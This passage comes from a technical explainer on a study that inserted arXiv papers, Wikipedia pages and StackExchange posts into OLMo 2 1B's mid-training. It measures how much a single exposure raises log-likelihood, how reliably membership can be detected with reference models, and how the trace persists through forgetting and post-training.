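gain = average log-likelihood per token under their model − average log-likelihood per token under AI2's model

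The effect of training on a document is the gain of the inserted document minus the gain of its held-out partner, averaged over all pairs. Suppose a pair consists of two physics papers:

| Paper | AI2's model | Model with insertions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (inserted) | −2.500 | −2.436 | 0.064 |
| B (held out) | −2.510 | −2.469 | 0.041 |

The difference is 0.064 − 0.041 = 0.023. Subtracting B's gain removes the effect of anything that made both papers more predictable, such as training on other physics papers.

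### The effect of one exposure

One exposure raised a document's log-likelihood by an average of 0.0221 nats (natural-log units) per token. This multiplies the probability of a typical token by e^0.0221, or about 1.022, so a probability of 0.300 would rise to about 0.307. Such a small change rarely alters the model's top prediction, which fits the finding that Pythia models reproduced little of a passage after one exposure.

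The effect is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. If training on a document had no effect, the coin flip would determine only the sign of each pair's difference. Banaei and colleagues therefore randomly reassigned the signs 100,000 times, and the average difference never came close to the observed 0.0221.

The differences varied widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.0309. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation would put only 76% of the differences above zero. The effect was therefore more consistent across most pairs than the standard deviation suggests, and a minority of very large differences increased the spread.

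### Documents that were never inserted

Paper B's gain in the example is realistic. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token on average, although neither model had trained on them. Held-out Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107 and StackExchange posts 0.0066.

The shift probably occurred because arXiv papers made up 60.8 million of the 67.3 million inserted tokens, so the model became better at predicting scientific papers in general. Differences in hardware and software could account for some of the shift, since AI2 used 256 GPUs and Banaei and colleagues used 16, but they would not easily explain why it was largest in the domain with the most inserted text. Two of AI2's own runs with different seeds differed by only 0.0001 on average on documents that neither had trained on.

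An inserted arXiv paper gained about 0.065 in total, but only 0.023 of that came from training on the paper itself. A study that compared two models but had no held-out papers would attribute the whole gain to memory of the inserted papers, and its estimate would be nearly three times the real effect. Across all sources, the estimate would be roughly double the real effect. *FictionalQA* revealed the same problem for invented facts, but here it affects ordinary documents that made up a tiny share of the training data.

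The controls must also be in the same format as the inserted documents. For 278 papers, Banaei and colleagues inserted text from the LaTeX source (the code in which scientists write papers) and compared it with held-out text extracted from PDF files. AI2's model separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84, although it had trained on neither. The researchers excluded these pairs from their main results, then scored both papers in each pair in the same format, which removed the difference. When they tested the PDF versions of papers inserted as LaTeX, the effect was about 35% as large as on the LaTeX text.

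### Identifying single documents

When AI2's model was the reference, the gain separated inserted from held-out documents with an AUC of 0.767. A threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of held-out documents caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones, compared with 1% for random guessing.

One reason is that the general shift differs so much between sources. Inserted StackExchange posts gained about 0.032 on average, less than arXiv papers that were never inserted. A single threshold must be high enough to exclude nearly all the held-out papers, so most inserted posts fall below it. The next table shows the results with a separate threshold for each source.

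| Source | Pairs | Effect, nats per token | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange posts | 1,000 | 0.0251 | 0.962 | 52.0% |
| Older Wikipedia pages missing from the training data | 600 | 0.0178 | 0.900 | 12.7% |
| New Wikipedia pages | 1,000 | 0.0182 | 0.874 | 8.5% |
| arXiv papers | 1,982 | 0.0232 | 0.718 | 5.5% |
| Openings of arXiv papers | 250 | 0.0264 | 0.713 | 2.8% |

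Overall, separate thresholds raised the detection rate from 3.8% to 16.5%. Membership had about as large an effect for arXiv papers as for StackExchange posts, but papers were much harder to identify because their gains varied more for other reasons.

For papers of at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC rose from 0.587 when the researchers scored only the first 16 tokens to 0.726 when they scored the first 4,096. Scoring the rest added almost nothing. Scoring more tokens reduces the random variation within a paper, but it can't remove differences in how much each paper benefits from training on related papers.

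Some of that variation comes from the design. Banaei and colleagues inserted thousands of documents together, and these shifted held-out documents by very different amounts. A single document would be easier to identify if it were the only difference between the two models. But an auditor is unlikely to have such a pair of models, because a developer who copies one arXiv paper has probably copied many.

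Dividing a document's gain by its standard error also improved detection. The standard error is larger for short documents and for those whose gain varies a lot from token to token. This standardised ratio identified 8.8% of inserted documents with one threshold for all sources and 31.4% with a separate threshold for each source. The AUC barely changed, because the improvement was mostly among the highest-scoring documents.

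Even these rates would be too low to support most accusations that a document was used in training. If one candidate in 500 was in the training data, fewer than 1% of the documents flagged by the simple gain would have been in it, compared with 79% if half of the candidates were.

### The importance of a reference model

Outsiders rarely have a model that differs from the target only in the inserted documents. Banaei and colleagues therefore compared four situations:

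| Reference | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Pairs needed to test a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (log-likelihood alone) | 0.519 | 1.4% | – |
| Checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| AI2's run with a different seed | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| AI2's run with the same seed | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

Log-likelihood alone was almost useless for telling which documents the model had trained on. In Hubble, Wei and colleagues likewise found AUCs close to chance for texts with one copy. In both experiments, some documents were harder to predict than others, and this variation hid the effect of exposure. A single exposure may therefore leave a measurable trace in a model even when the usual membership tests find nothing.

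The best score without a reference compares each token's log-probability with the average log-probability under the model's predicted distribution at that position. It had an AUC of 0.566, compared with 0.559 for Min-K%++ and 0.527 for Min-K% Prob. Min-K% Prob did better than Min-K%++ on the benchmark that Shi and colleagues built, perhaps because that benchmark does not match documents on difficulty.

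Changing the random seed made little difference to the reference, so an auditor doesn't need to reproduce the exact order of the data. But this reference used AI2's exact mixture of training data. An auditor who had to reconstruct the mixture from a published description would probably do worse, and most commercial models have no such description.

### Why 13 pairs are enough for a collection

When a publisher tests a whole collection, the gains of many documents count together, and the random variation partly cancels out.

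The average difference between inserted and held-out documents is 0.0221, with a standard deviation of 0.0309. For an average over 13 pairs, the standard deviation falls to 0.0309 / √13, or 0.0086. A test with a 5% false-positive rate requires an average of at least 1.645 standard deviations, which is 0.0141. If the model did train on the collection, the average will exceed this threshold about 80% of the time. Statisticians call this 80% power. The general formula is

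pairs needed = ((1.645 + 0.842) × standard deviation / effect)²

The 0.842 is the extra margin, in standard deviations, that gives 80% power. With these figures the formula gives 12.1, which rounds up to 13 pairs. The formula assumes a bell curve, so Banaei and colleagues checked the result by repeatedly drawing 13 real pairs, and the test succeeded in 81% of the draws. With the standardised ratio, seven pairs were enough.

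The checkpoint from before mid-training had not learned from the new data mixture, so when it was the reference, the differences varied more relative to the effect. In the formula, the number of pairs needed rises with the square of the ratio of that variation to the effect, so this reference needed 87 pairs.

The test works only if the held-out documents come from the same kind of source as the documents being tested. When the researchers compared 13 arXiv papers that were never inserted with held-out StackExchange posts, the test gave a false positive in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more papers would make this error more likely, because the average difference between the two sources would remain and be measured more precisely.

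A publisher could create valid controls by writing articles in similar pairs and publishing one article from each pair at random. The publisher would still need a close reference model, though. Random strings are more practical for outsiders because they don't require one.

### From one copy to 32

To study repetition, Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers between 2 and 32 times.

| Copies | Effect, nats per token | Caught at 1% false positives |
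|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |

The effect reached 0.3281 with 16 copies and 0.7258 with 32, growing nearly in proportion to the number of copies. It must eventually level off because no token can have a probability above 1, but it showed no sign of doing so by 32 copies.

Detection rose more slowly than the effect because the differences between papers also grew. Most papers became detectable when the number of copies rose from four to eight. These rates are rough because each repetition count above one had only about 100 pairs, except 32 copies, which had 40. With so few held-out papers, one or two unusually high scores determine the threshold.

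In another 60 pairs, the researchers placed four copies of each paper within 1% of the training run. The effect was 0.0757, close to the 0.0802 for four copies spread over the whole run. Bunching the copies together seems to have made little difference, at least within this stage. The copies were in separate batches, unlike the copyright traps that shared a context window in CroissantLLM.

### Early and late insertions

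In the finished model, documents inserted near the start of mid-training had about the same effect as documents inserted near the end, with only a slight upward trend in between. This result alone would suggest that the model forgot almost nothing over tens of billions of tokens.

Banaei and colleagues scored every document with 24 checkpoints of their model and the matching checkpoints of AI2's model. The difference in scores between inserted and held-out documents was close to zero before the model trained on a document, as expected. It jumped after the model trained on the document, then began to decline.

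| Inserted | Highest measured effect | Share left at the end | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After step 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.018 |

The learning rate fell steadily to zero, which explains both columns. An early document changed the parameters a lot, but the many steps that followed, most of them also at fairly high rates, overwrote most of what the model had learned from it. A late document changed the parameters only slightly, but little training remained to erase the change. The two effects nearly cancelled out.

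Forgetting was probably greater than these percentages suggest. The researchers had a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, so they first measured the gain about 500 steps after the insertion on average, when some of it had already faded.

Across all documents, 68% of the highest measured effect remained after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Chang and colleagues' decay line for invented facts gives similar figures, about 72%, 41% and 15%, if it starts from a measurement 500 steps after the insertion. The agreement may be partly luck, because the experiments used different models, batch sizes and learning rates.

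The cancellation depends on the learning rate schedule. In Hubble, Wei and colleagues found no trace of text from the first quarter of training and the strongest memory of text from the last. Hubble's learning rate started at 0.0004 and never fell below 0.00004. OLMo 2's mid-training started at about 0.000074, a rate Hubble reached only roughly four-fifths of the way through training. Later training therefore overwrote text from Hubble's first quarter much more than it overwrote any document in OLMo 2's mid-training, while Hubble's latest text was still trained at a substantial learning rate. Inserting sensitive text early may thus protect it in a full pretraining run but do little within a final stage like OLMo 2's.

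In Schwarzschild and colleagues' fine-tuning runs with a falling learning rate, the canaries inserted latest were memorised least, probably because the runs were short and early canaries had less time to fade.

### Pythia's result on training order

The first large study of training order found that it made no difference to memorisation. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues prompted the Pythia models with the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and checked whether the models reproduced the next 32. The researchers had expected the models to memorise late text better, but the memorised sequences were spread through the training data as evenly as random events that occur at a constant rate. They concluded that developers could not prevent memorisation by moving text to the beginning or end of training.

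Later work on the same models reached a different conclusion with a more sensitive measure. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used log-likelihood instead of verbatim extraction. They grouped about 14,300 training sequences by when Pythia had trained on them, and compared each group with 2,000 held-out sequences:

memorisation = change in the log-likelihood of the trained-on group − change in the log-likelihood of the held-out group

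Both changes are measured from the checkpoint just before the model trained on the group. The held-out sequences show how much the model would have improved anyway, so the method does not need a second training run. It assumes that the model would otherwise have improved equally on both groups.

The immediate gain was larger early in training, when the learning rate was high. But by the end of the first pass through the data, the model had forgotten much of the early text, and the most recent text had the largest remaining gain. Lesci and colleagues proposed the same explanation that Banaei and colleagues later gave for OLMo 2. The two tendencies did not cancel out in Pythia, perhaps because the first pass ended at step 95,000 of 143,000, well before the learning rate reached its minimum.

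The advantage of late text is small for any single sequence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the correlation between a sequence's position in training and its log-likelihood in Pythia and OLMo models. The correlation was usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but it was clear when measured over enough sequences. Developers shuffle their data at random, so a model trained independently should show no correlation with that order. The paper could therefore use the order to test whether one model was derived from another, and the correlation was usually still detectable after fine-tuning.

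Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, now accept that models memorise text better when it appears late in training. Their paper, which has the same lead author as the original Pythia study, says better methods overturned that study's result. OLMo 2's mid-training is an important exception because a learning rate that falls to zero can remove most of the advantage of late text.

### After post-training

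Developers usually turn a pretrained model into an assistant through post-training. For OLMo 2 1B, this starts with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, continues with direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and ends with training on problems whose answers a program can check. Banaei and colleagues put both their model and AI2's through all three stages with identical data and settings.

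| Stage | Effect, nats per token | Share of the original effect | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| After mid-training | 0.0221 | 100% | 0.767 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.0155 | 70% | 0.731 |
| After preference optimisation | 0.0199 | 90% | 0.708 |
| After training on checkable problems | 0.0196 | 89% | 0.697 |

The average effect barely shrank, but the differences between pairs became noisier. A test of the finished assistant would need about 21 pairs instead of 13, according to the formula for collections.

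Post-training also changed which documents were easiest to identify. The AUC for StackExchange posts fell from 0.962 to 0.745, while the AUC for arXiv papers rose slightly, from 0.718 to 0.737. Across all pairs, the effects before and after post-training had a correlation of only 0.32, so a document that stood out in the base model might not stand out in the assistant.

These results rely on a control that went through the same post-training, and an outsider would not have such a control. They show that the trace remains in the model after post-training, but not that someone with access only to a commercial assistant could find it.

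### Limits of the experiment

All of this evidence comes from one small model and 50 billion tokens of training at a fairly low learning rate. A document that appeared halfway through OLMo 2 1B's pretraining was followed by more than 950,000 further pretraining steps, about 40 times the length of mid-training. How much the model retains from a single exposure after that many steps is unknown. Larger models may retain more, as they did in Hubble.

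Two features of the design probably made detection easier than it would be in practice. Every inserted document started at the beginning of a context window, unlike many ordinary documents, and the researchers scored it in the same windows. The control model was also closer to the target than any model an outsider could obtain. However, the researchers tested only scores based on token probabilities, and methods that use gradients or a model's internal state might detect more.

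Banaei and colleagues specified only the comparison of gains in advance. They added the standardised ratio, the separate thresholds, the collection-level test and the analyses of timing and post-training later. The average effect of one exposure is large enough relative to its error that these later additions hardly matter. The detection rates with separate thresholds are less certain, because each threshold depends on only a few held-out documents.
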